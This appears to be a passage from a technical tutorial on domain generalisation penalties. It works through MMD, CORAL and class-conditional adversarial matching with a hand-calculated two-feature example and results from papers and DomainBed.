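# Penalties that match training environments for domain generalisation: MMD, CORAL, V-REx, Fish, Fishr and LDIFS

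## Training environments and the penalised objective

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, countries, seasons or drawing styles, so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. Models often lose accuracy on a new source because some of the patterns that helped on the training sources do not hold there. One family of methods keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a penalty that grows when some statistic differs between sources. The statistic may describe a neural network's features, its losses or the gradients used to train it. The hope is that whatever is consistent across the training sources will also hold in the new one.

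### Environments, adaptation and risk

An *environment*, which many papers call a *domain*, is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, defined a domain as a joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and illustrated it with blood samples. A machine measures the cells in each patient's blood, and an expert marks each cell as, for instance, a lymphocyte or not. The measurements vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is an environment. Because marking cells by hand takes a long time, a useful classifier would learn from the patients whose cells an expert has already marked and then work on new patients with no further training.

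That last condition separates domain generalisation from *domain adaptation*. Both use labelled data, but adaptation also trains on unlabelled inputs from the target environment, whereas generalisation has no data from that environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out this distinction. For the blood samples, adaptation would mean a new round of training for every patient.

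Some of the penalties began as adaptation methods. In *Deep CORAL*, Sun and Saenko (2016) compared labelled source images with unlabelled images from the test environment. In domain generalisation, the same formula compares the training environments with one another, so the penalty can only help if the differences among them partly indicate how the test environment will differ. Krueger and colleagues (2020) make this assumption explicit in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They expect the test environment to differ in the same ways as the training environments do, though perhaps by much more.

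The *risk* of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The loss $\ell$ could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Neural networks usually train on a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy, which also penalises confidence in wrong answers. The ideal is to minimise the largest risk over all environments that could arise, but nobody has data from all of them. The default is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the training data and ignores which environment each example came from.

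A network $f(x) = w(\phi(x))$ consists of a part $\phi$ that turns the input into a vector, called the *representation*, and a final classifier $w$ that turns this vector into a prediction. Some penalties act only on the representation.

### A two-feature example

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates how ERM goes wrong with a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other, the relationship between background and label changes between countries while the relationship between the animal's shape and the label stays the same.

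Here, shape is an *invariant feature*, meaning that the probability of each label given the feature is the same in every environment. Background is a *spurious feature* because the probability of each label given the background changes between environments.

A simplified version has two features, and every calculation can be done by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, each half the time. Shape $s$ and colour $c$ also take the values +1 and −1. Shape equals the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour equals the label 90% of the time in training environment A, 80% in training environment B and 10% at test. Shape and colour are independent given the label, and A and B contain equal amounts of data.

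| Rule | A | B | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Predict the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always predict +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

ERM predicts from colour. Over the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, while the reverse has probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Following colour is therefore correct in about 65% of the cases where the two disagree, and no rule that uses both features can exceed 85% accuracy overall. A logistic regression that minimises cross-entropy makes the same decisions because it gives colour a weight of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, which is larger than shape's weight of $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$.

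Even a method that minimised the worst training risk would choose colour, because colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in both A and B. The only evidence against colour is that its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% while the accuracy of shape stays the same. Pooling the data removes that evidence, because it leaves only colour's overall accuracy of 85%. For the same reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets.

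The example is a miniature of *Colored MNIST*, a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so predictions from shape alone can be at most 75% accurate. They then gave each image one of two colours according to its final label, swapping the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 at test. Small networks trained with ERM were 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% at test. The same networks on greyscale images got 73.5% and 73.0%.

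These figures differ slightly from the hand calculation. The networks probably exceeded 85% training accuracy by memorising some individual images, and their test accuracy above 10% suggests that they did not rely on colour for every image.

Colored MNIST is an extreme case by design. Its spurious feature is easier to learn than the invariant one and more predictive in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses at test. ERM can fail even without this reversal. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) constructed a linear problem with four binary features in which ERM scored 97% in training and 57% at test, although using a single invariant feature would have given 93% in both.

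### Correlation shift, diversity shift and label shift

The cow on the beach is an example of *correlation shift*, a change between environments in how a feature relates to the label. Sand appeared in the training photographs, but with camels.

*Diversity shift* is a change in the kind of inputs. A model trained on photographs of dogs and horses may have to classify pencil sketches of them. The sketches contain strokes and blank paper that were in no training image, so the model learned nothing about how those features relate to the label.

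In *label shift*, the labels become more or less common. Flu causes much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer of the people who visit a clinic with a cough in July have flu. A model trained on winter patients will diagnose flu too often in summer.

The first two terms come from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, who also gave them a measure. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ range over the features that do not determine the label. Some values of $z$ occur in only one of the two environments (the set $\mathcal{S}$), and others occur in both (the set $\mathcal{T}$). Then

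$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is half the total probability that falls on features found in only one environment. Correlation shift sums the differences in label probabilities between environments over the features they share, and the square root gives rare features little weight.

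With colour as $z$, the two-feature example has no diversity shift, since both colours occur in every environment. Its correlation shift is 0.10 between A and B, and 0.75 between the pooled training data and the test environment. A penalty therefore has to use the shift of 0.10 to favour a predictor that still works under a shift of 0.75.

Ye and colleagues assume no label shift in these definitions and note that reweighting the examples can correct for it. To measure diversity shift and correlation shift on real data, they trained a network to predict which environment an example came from, then estimated both shifts from its features. Most benchmark datasets had a lot of one shift and little of the other. PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, has mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST has mainly correlation shift.

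Researchers have since used this vocabulary for data other than images. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) produced diversity shift in 40 tables of numerical data by removing a connected region from the middle of each and holding it out for testing.

### Average risk plus a penalty

The penalised methods share one objective. For $m$ training environments and a model with weights $\theta$, training minimises

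$$L(\theta) = \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets its strength. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM, provided the environments are equally large. Conventions differ a little between papers. Krueger and colleagues, for example, add up the risks instead of averaging them, so with two environments their weight of 100 corresponds to $\lambda = 50$ here.

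In the two-feature example, with the error rate as the risk, the colour rule has an average risk of 0.15 and the shape rule 0.25. Shape wins only if

$$\lambda\,(\Omega_{\text{colour}} - \Omega_{\text{shape}}) > 0.10.$$

If the penalty is equal for the two rules, no value of $\lambda$ will help. A very large $\lambda$ can also favour a useless rule. Always predicting +1 is perfectly invariant but has a risk of 0.50. If that rule has no penalty and the shape rule has a small one, perhaps from sampling noise, the useless rule has the lower objective once $\lambda\,\Omega_{\text{shape}}$ exceeds 0.25. Sun and Saenko describe the same collapse in a deep network, which could map every input to a single point and so reduce their penalty to zero. The risk term is there to prevent this.

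The remaining choice is $\Omega$. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) argue that most recent methods differ only in the statistic they match, and they sort the methods by whether that statistic concerns features, predictors or gradients. A gradient lists how the loss would change with a small change in each weight.

MMD and CORAL compare features across training environments. Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) used MMD for domain generalisation in neural networks in *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning*, and CORAL is the penalty from *Deep CORAL*. V-REx, from Krueger and colleagues, compares risks. Fish, by Shi and colleagues, and Fishr compare gradients, though Fish does so indirectly, through the order of its training steps.

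| Method | Statistic | Compared between |
|---|---|---|
| MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) | Distribution of the features | Training environments |
| CORAL (correlation alignment) | Covariance of the features, in some versions also their mean | Training environments |
| V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) | Risk | Training environments |
| Fish | Average gradient | Training environments |
| Fishr | Variance of the gradients of single examples | Training environments |
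| LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space) | Features of the same inputs | Fine-tuned model and pre-trained model |

Unlike the other penalties, LDIFS compares two models instead of environments. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) designed it for a different problem in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. Large pre-trained models that are trained further on a narrow task (*fine-tuning*) tend to get worse at recognising things outside that task. The LDIFS penalty is the average squared distance between the features that the pre-trained and fine-tuned models compute for the same training inputs. The objective is still a loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty, but the argument from invariance does not apply. Randomly swapping the environment labels "A" and "B" in the two-feature example would not change the LDIFS penalty, so colour's drop from 90%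 to 80% between environments does not increase the penalty for using colour. Any robustness has to come from the pre-trained model.

### The origin in distributional variance

The idea of shrinking differences between training environments for the sake of an unseen one goes back to Muandet and colleagues. Their method, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), predates the neural versions and relies on kernels. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and it also offers a way to turn a whole distribution into one point $\mu$ in a high-dimensional space. With a suitable kernel, different distributions always land on different points. For $N$ environments with points $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ and centre $\bar\mu$, the *distributional variance* is

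$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when all the environments have the same distribution of inputs. DICA looks for a projection of the data that makes this quantity small and still keeps the information that the inputs carry about the label. It finds the projection by solving an eigenvalue problem, with no gradient descent.

The method assumes that the probability of a label given the input is stable across environments, or at least varies smoothly with the distribution of inputs. This is reasonable for blood cells, whose type depends on their chemistry in every patient. It is less plausible in the two-feature example, where the probability that an input with colour +1 and shape −1 has label +1 is 75% in A, 57% in B and under 4% at test.

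With two environments, the distributional variance equals $\tfrac14\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2$, which is a quarter of the first penalty in the table, the squared MMD between the environments.

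## Matching feature distributions with MMD and CORAL

MMD and CORAL depend only on a network's features, not on the labels. Because the network learns those features, training can lower either penalty by changing a feature or by removing it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Let $u$ be the feature vector of an input from environment A, and $v$ that of an input from environment B. A common kernel is the Gaussian,

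$$k(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. The point $\mu_A$ that represents environment A is itself a function, $\mu_A(\cdot)=\mathbb{E}[k(u,\cdot)]$. Its value at any location is the average similarity between that location and the features from A. The MMD is the distance between two such points, and its square works out as

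$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v),$$

where $u'$ and $v'$ are second, independent draws from A and B. The first two terms measure how similar two examples from the same environment are, and the last measures how similar two examples from different environments are. If the environments have the same distribution, these averages cancel. The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition: the MMD is the largest difference in average value, between A and B, of any function of norm at most 1 in the space that the kernel defines.

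The kernel determines which differences between environments the MMD detects. With the plain dot product $k(u,v)=u\cdot v$, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two mean vectors, so environments with equal means but different spreads have an MMD of zero. The Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference in distribution, but in practice this depends heavily on its width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very large compared with the distances between features, the squared MMD is close to $\lVert\mathbb{E}u-\mathbb{E}v\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, which again compares only means. If $\sigma$ is very small, every example is similar only to itself, and the penalty gives almost no gradient.

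Training estimates the expectations from a batch. With $n$ feature vectors from A and $m$ from B, the simplest estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(u_i,u_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(v_i,v_j)-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(u_i,v_j).$$

Every term is a smooth function of the features, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it along with the classification loss. But the first two sums include the similarity of each example to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. On average this makes the estimate too large by

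$$\frac{1-\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')}{n}+\frac{1-\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')}{m}.$$

This excess shrinks when the features within each environment cluster together. Minimising the simple estimate on small batches therefore pushes the network to squeeze its features together even if the environments already match. Leaving out the self-comparisons and dividing by $n(n-1)$ and $m(m-1)$ instead of $n^2$ and $m^2$ removes the bias, though the estimate can then be negative.

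### MMD-AAE

Several papers that researchers cite as "Li et al. 2018" concern domain generalisation, so first names are useful here. Haoliang Li and colleagues, whose paper brought MMD into neural domain generalisation, called their method MMD-AAE, for an adversarial autoencoder with an MMD penalty. They started from the distributional variance of Muandet and colleagues and bounded the spread of $K$ environments around their centre $\bar\mu$ by the average MMD over pairs:

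$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert\;\le\;\frac1{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert .$$

The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because $\mu_i-\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu_i-\mu_j$ over all $j$. The average squared distance from the centre is exactly half the average squared distance between pairs. So a network that brings every pair of environments together also reduces the quantity that DICA minimised by solving an eigenvalue problem.

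Matching every pair of $K$ environments requires $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. Nguyen (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, cut this to one, between the worst environment and all environments pooled. That method applies MMD to the losses of individual examples instead of their features, partly because a loss is a single number, while a feature vector may have thousands.

MMD-AAE trains four networks. An encoder $\phi$ turns an input into a feature vector, a classifier $w$ predicts the label from that vector, a decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the input from it, and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell the encoder's vectors from random draws. The objective has four terms:

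$$\min_{\phi,\,w,\,g}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_0L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1R_{\text{MMD}}+\lambda_2J_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled training data. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between each input and its reconstruction $g(\phi(x))$. It penalises mapping all inputs to a single point, because $g$ cannot reconstruct different inputs from the same point. $R_{\text{MMD}}$ is the average pairwise MMD from the bound above.

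The last term sets up a contest over the overall shape of the feature distribution:

$$J_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\text{Laplace}}\big[\log D(h)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1-D(\phi(x))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator raises $J_{\text{adv}}$ by giving high scores to draws $h$ from a Laplace distribution and low scores to the encoder's features. The encoder lowers $J_{\text{adv}}$ by making its features resemble those draws. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, so the features tend to be sparse, with most entries close to zero for any one input.

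Haoliang Li and colleagues used MMD to align features across the training environments, and intended the fixed prior to keep the representation from overfitting to those environments. The argument for the prior is plausible but incomplete, because training uses no images from the test environment, so nothing forces the encoder to map them to the same region as the training images.

Haoliang Li and colleagues tested the method on rotated MNIST digits, with a different rotation angle for each environment, and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09) that share five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. They held out each environment in turn for testing. They reported an average accuracy of 72.3% on VLCS, against 70.2% for the next-best method, and 89.8% against 89.1% on the rotated digits.

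These accuracies are for the whole four-part system, so they do not separate the effect of MMD from that of the reconstruction and the prior. The total lead on the digits is 0.7 points, which leaves little to attribute to any single term.

### CORAL

CORAL began as a way of adapting to a known target. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) described a linear version that needs only a few lines of code. It starts from features with zero mean and unit variance in each environment. It multiplies the labelled source features by $C_S^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which removes the correlations between them (*whitening*). It then multiplies the result by $C_T^{1/2}$, the square root of the target covariance (*recolouring*). An ordinary classifier is then trained on the transformed source features, which are correlated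 in the same way as the target's.

The CORAL paper gives the example of a target domain made up of Western films, in which most people wear hats. Features for heads and hats will then be correlated in the target data, and recolouring gives the source data the same correlation. Unlabelled target data are enough because computing a covariance needs no labels.

The linear method transforms only the source features. Sun and colleagues argued that this is an advantage, because transforming one environment can bridge the difference between the two, whereas applying the same transformation to both can only find a space in which the difference disappears. Sun and Saenko's Deep CORAL instead processes both environments with the same network. Domain generalisation can't use the one-sided transformation because it has no target covariance to recolour the source features with.

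For $d$ features, the Deep CORAL loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac1{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Each training step computes both covariance matrices from the current batch, subtracts one from the other, squares and adds the entries, and divides by $4d^2$.

Sun and Saenko's original experiment used Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object in three environments: Amazon product images, DSLR photographs and webcam photographs. They started from AlexNet, an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained it on labelled images from one environment (the source) and unlabelled images from another (the target). They applied the loss to the last layer, whose 31 outputs are the class scores. Average accuracy over the six source–target pairs was 72.1% with Deep CORAL and 70.1% with no adaptation. Linear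 CORAL reached 70.4%, and DAN, an adaptation method that uses MMD with several kernels, reached 71.3%.

Most of the gain came from two of the pairs. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.4% between Amazon and webcam images, and from 63.8% to 66.8% between Amazon and DSLR images. Between webcam and DSLR images, it was already above 95% and barely changed. When Sun and Saenko trained without the penalty on the Amazon-to-webcam task, the covariance distance ended up at least 100 times as large as with the penalty, so ordinary fine-tuning was making the environments' features less alike.

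These results are evidence for adaptation, because the training data included every target image without its label. To use the same formula for domain generalisation, one applies it to pairs of training environments and averages:

$$\Omega_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac1{4d^2}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2 .$$

CORAL is also closely related to MMD. Sun and colleagues noted that it resembles MMD with the polynomial kernel $(1+u\cdot v)^2$, and expanding the square shows how close the two are. The kernel equals $1+2\,u\cdot v+(u\cdot v)^2$, so

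$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{poly}}=2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}u-\mathbb{E}v\rVert^2+\lVert M_A-M_B\rVert_F^2,$$

where $M_A=\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the matrix of average products of features, which equals the covariance matrix when the means are zero. For features with zero mean, then, CORAL is this MMD divided by $4d^2$. It has no kernel width to choose, but it cannot detect differences in skewness or in any other property beyond the covariance.

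### The versions in DomainBed

Many later papers test MMD and CORAL as implemented in DomainBed, the open-source testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their comparison of methods. Both implementations differ from the original methods.

DomainBed's MMD keeps only the feature penalty from MMD-AAE, without the decoder, discriminator or Laplace prior. Its only setting of its own is the penalty's weight, which is 1 by default and varies between 0.1 and 10 in the random search. For photographs, the features come from ResNet-50, a much larger network than those in the original experiments. A DomainBed score labelled "MMD" with a citation of Li et al. is therefore a test of the $R_{\text{MMD}}$ term, and the full MMD-AAE might do better or worse.

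DomainBed's CORAL matches the means of the features as well as their covariances. The linear version of CORAL did not need to match means because it standardised the features first. Deep CORAL does not standardise them, and its loss compares only covariances, which are computed after subtracting the mean. If the only difference between two hospitals' images were that every feature was one unit higher in one set, the Deep CORAL loss would be zero. DomainBed's mean-matching term penalises that difference.

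The scaling can differ too. In one published implementation for training environments, *algorithms/deepCORAL.py*, the penalty is the average squared difference between the entries of the two mean vectors plus the same average for the two covariance matrices. This divides the sum of squared covariance differences by $d^2$, instead of by $4d^2$ as in Sun and Saenko's formula. A weight of 1 in this code has the same effect on the covariances as a weight of 4 in their formula, so a value of $\lambda$ copied from one to the other needs adjusting.

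The penalty's effect also depends on the layer it is applied to. DomainBed penalises the representation, before the final classifier, whereas Sun and Saenko penalised the class scores. Halving every feature divides the covariance loss by 16, and doubling the classifier's weights then restores the same predictions. A network can therefore lower the penalty without matching the distributions any better, although weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits how far this goes. This does not work with class scores, because shrinking them makes predictions less confident and so raises the cross-entropy on examples the network classifies correctly.

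In DomainBed's own results neither penalty improved on ERM by more than a fraction of a point on average.

### The two features under MMD and CORAL

In the two-feature example, colour is +1 for half of the inputs in A and half of the inputs in B. It agrees with the label more often in A, but MMD and CORAL don't use the labels. A representation made of colour alone has the same distribution in both environments, and so does one made of shape alone, so both penalties are zero for either representation, whatever kernel MMD uses. Colour has the lower risk, 0.15 against 0.25, so it also has the lower penalised objective at every value of $\lambda$.

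Unlabelled test data would not help either, because colour is also +1 for half of the test inputs, even though it now disagrees with the label 90% of the time. Deep CORAL in its original setting, which uses unlabelled test inputs, would therefore not penalise a colour feature.

Keeping both features does produce a penalty. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both environments. The covariance between them is the average of $s\times c$. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so its average product with the label is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. The same calculation for colour gives 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so their covariance is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ in A and $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ in B:

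$$C_A-C_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{0.1^2+0.1^2}{4\times2^2}=0.00125.$$

A Gaussian kernel with $\sigma^2=2$ gives a squared MMD of about 0.0010. The table also lists the cross-entropy on the pooled training data of the best predictor for each choice of features.

| Features kept | Error | Cross-entropy | CORAL loss | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
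| Shape and colour | 0.15 | 0.354 | 0.00125 | 0.0010 |
| Colour only | 0.15 | 0.423 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes things worse here. A network can remove the mismatch by dropping either feature, but dropping shape raises the cross-entropy by only 0.068, compared with 0.208 for dropping colour. If the network can only keep or drop features at their present scale, then once $\lambda$ exceeds about 55 the CORAL objective is lower with colour alone than with both features together. Shape alone does not minimise the objective at any value of $\lambda$.

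The discrepancy is also small compared with sampling error. With 32 examples from each environment, the simple MMD estimate exceeds the true value by about 0.032 on average, which is more than 30 times the true value itself. For CORAL, the standard error of the difference between the two sample covariances is about 0.23, while the true difference is 0.1. Averaging over many batches reduces the noise in the gradient but does not remove the bias of the simple MMD estimate.

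This example is a pure correlation shift, which is the worst case for penalties that ignore labels. Such penalties help more when the environment directly affects the inputs. Suppose each input had a third feature that was +1 throughout A and −1 throughout B, just as the stain on tissue slides can differ between hospitals. Matching would remove that feature without reducing accuracy.

Label shift causes the opposite error. If 80% of the labels in B were +1 while A stayed balanced, the shape feature would average 0 in A and 0.3 in B. MMD and the mean-matching version of CORAL would then penalise shape, even though it would predict the label as reliably as before.

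### Bringing in the labels

The mismatch in colour appears when we look at each label separately. Among inputs with label +1, the average colour is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, while the average shape is 0.5 in both. For label −1, the signs reverse. A penalty equal to the squared difference between A and B in these class averages, averaged over the two labels, is $0.2^2=0.04$ for colour and 0 for shape. By the earlier condition for comparing the two rules, the shape rule beats the colour rule when $0.04\lambda>0.10$, or $\lambda>2.5$.

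When the penalty matches features within each label, a model that uses both shape and colour no longer risks losing the wrong one. Given the label, only colour differs between environments, so dropping shape does not reduce the penalty. The penalty also does not penalise shape in the label shift example, because the average shape given the label stays at 0.5 however common the label is.

*Class-conditional matching* compares feature distributions within each class. Almost any marginal penalty, meaning one that ignores the label, has a class-conditional counterpart. *HADUA* (2026), a method for recognising emotions in people who were not in the training data, defines conditional MMD as the average MMD within each class. It is an adaptation method with no target labels, so it uses the model's own predictions instead, and wrong predictions could lead it to match the wrong groups. Domain generalisation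 avoids this problem because every training environment has labels.

Labels can also enter through the gradients of the final classifier. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) established a duality between the moments of the features and the derivatives of the classifier's loss. For example, with squared error and a linear classifier $w$, the second derivative of $\tfrac12(w\cdot u-y)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $uu^\top$. Its average is the matrix $M$ above, so matching second derivatives across environments means matching the same statistic as CORAL does for features with zero mean. The average first derivative also contains the average of $y\,u$, which for colour is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, so matching gradients can detect a change that matching covariances misses.

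### Adversarial matching

The best-known class-conditional method for domain generalisation replaces the kernel with a trained network. It builds on domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), from Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues. In DANN, a discriminator is trained to predict which environment a feature vector came from, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction impossible. A *gradient-reversal layer* between them lets one backward pass train both. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so each step updates the discriminator to reduce its loss and the encoder to increase that loss.

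Ya Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, worked out what the encoder minimises in this contest for any number of environments. For a fixed encoder, the best discriminator assigns a feature vector $t$ to environment $m$ with probability $P_m(t)/\sum_nP_n(t)$. Substituting this into the objective leaves a constant plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each environment's distribution from their common average. This divergence is zero only if all the distributions are equal, so in theory DANN has the same optimum as MMD with a Gaussian kernel. It also has the same weakness on the colour feature, since no discriminator can tell A from B by colour alone.

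Ya Li and colleagues argued that ignoring the labels was a mistake for most image problems. Earlier methods assumed that the probability of a label given the input stays the same across environments, which is reasonable if the input causes the label. In images, the class usually causes the appearance, so a change in appearance tends to alter both the distribution of inputs and the probability of a label given an input. Li and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits at different rotations, where the distribution of images of each digit depends on the angle.

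They therefore gave each class its own discriminator, which compares only examples with that label. In the two-feature example, the best discriminator for label +1 gives an input of colour +1 a probability of $0.9/(0.9+0.8)\approx53\%$ of coming from A, and an input of colour −1 a probability of $0.1/(0.1+0.2)\approx33\%$. Colour is therefore weak evidence of where an input came from, with a divergence of about 0.01, but for shape the probability is exactly 50% and the divergence is 0.

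Splitting the data by class leaves each discriminator with few examples, so Ya Li and colleagues added another discriminator that compares all classes at once, with examples weighted to correct for class frequencies. In an environment with $N$ examples and $L$ classes, each example of class $j$ has weight $N/(L\,N_j)$, where $N_j$ is the number of examples in that class. If the environment has 80 dogs and 20 cats, each dog has weight 0.625 and each cat 2.5, so the two classes count equally. This prevents differences in class frequencies between environments from looking like differences in features.

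Their experiments compared the variants on the same networks. The table gives the average accuracy over the four choices of test environment, calculated from their results for each.

| Training objective | Rotated digits | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 85.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Plus one discriminator that ignores labels | 87.4% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Plus one discriminator per class | 86.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
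| Plus one discriminator with class weights | 88.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Plus both kinds that use labels | 88.2% | 69.6% | 68.9% |

Using the labels helped on all three datasets, by between 0.9 and 1.4 points over the discriminator that ignores them. The detailed results fit the theory less well. On the digits, where each class had only 80 to 160 training examples per environment, the per-class discriminators did worse than the one that ignored labels. On PACS, the per-class discriminators did best alone, and adding the weighted discriminator lowered the average slightly. Ya Li and colleagues gave no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Matching without labels gained 2.3 points on PACS, whose environments differ mainly in style. This suggests that the failure on colour is specific to correlation shift.

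Adversarial training has its own difficulties. DomainBed's random search covers one weight for MMD, but for the adversarial methods it also covers the discriminator's learning rate, weight decay and number of steps per encoder step, as well as a gradient penalty and a momentum setting. *Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization* (Zhu, 2022) showed that the feature space collapsed under adversarial alignment on VLCS.

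DomainBed calls the method of Ya Li and colleagues C-DANN, and others write CDANN. The citations are confusing because the DomainBed paper alone cites four different works as Li et al. 2018. Ya Li is the first author of two of them, with nearly the same team. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018) has the same aim of matching features within each class, and states that this works only if the label frequencies do not change between training and test.

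| First author | Venue | Method | Name in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haoliang Li | CVPR | MMD between environments, with an adversarial autoencoder | MMD |
| Ya Li | ECCV | Adversarial matching within each class | C-DANN |
| Ya Li | AAAI | Features with the same distribution given the label | Not included |
| Da Li | AAAI | Meta-learning, which rehearses the move to a new environment during training | MLDG |

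### A class-conditional method from 2026

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, designed a method for environments where label frequencies and the appearance of each class change together. Their starting point is a bound on the risk in a held-out environment $i$, in terms of the risk on the remaining environments, written $-i$:

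$$R_i\le R_{-i}+\sum_c|\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c}+L\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c}).$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, $R_{-i,c}$ is the risk on that class, and $P_{i,c}$ is the distribution of its features. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The middle term is the contribution of label shift. It is small if the model is accurate on every class, because changes in class frequency then have little effect on the risk. The last term is the mismatch that class-conditional methods are meant to reduce. Between A and B it is $0.2L$ for colour, since a tenth of the probability has to move from +1 to −1, and 0 for shape.

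Their method, RC-ALIGN, avoids both kernels and discriminators. It computes the average feature vector, or *centroid*, $m_{j,c}$ of each class $c$ in each environment $j$. For an example with features $u$ and label $y$ from environment $i$, the penalty is

$$-\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\log\frac{\exp(-\mathrm{dist}(u,m_{j,y}))}{\sum_{(j',c')}\exp(-\mathrm{dist}(u,m_{j',c'}))}.$$

Minimising this pulls the example towards the centroids of its own class in other environments and away from the centroids of other classes. Sending every input to one point would not minimise it, because it also separates the classes. Estimating a centroid takes far fewer examples than training a discriminator for each class. Training holds out each environment in turn, takes a gradient step on the others, and updates the model according to how well that step worked on the held-out environment.

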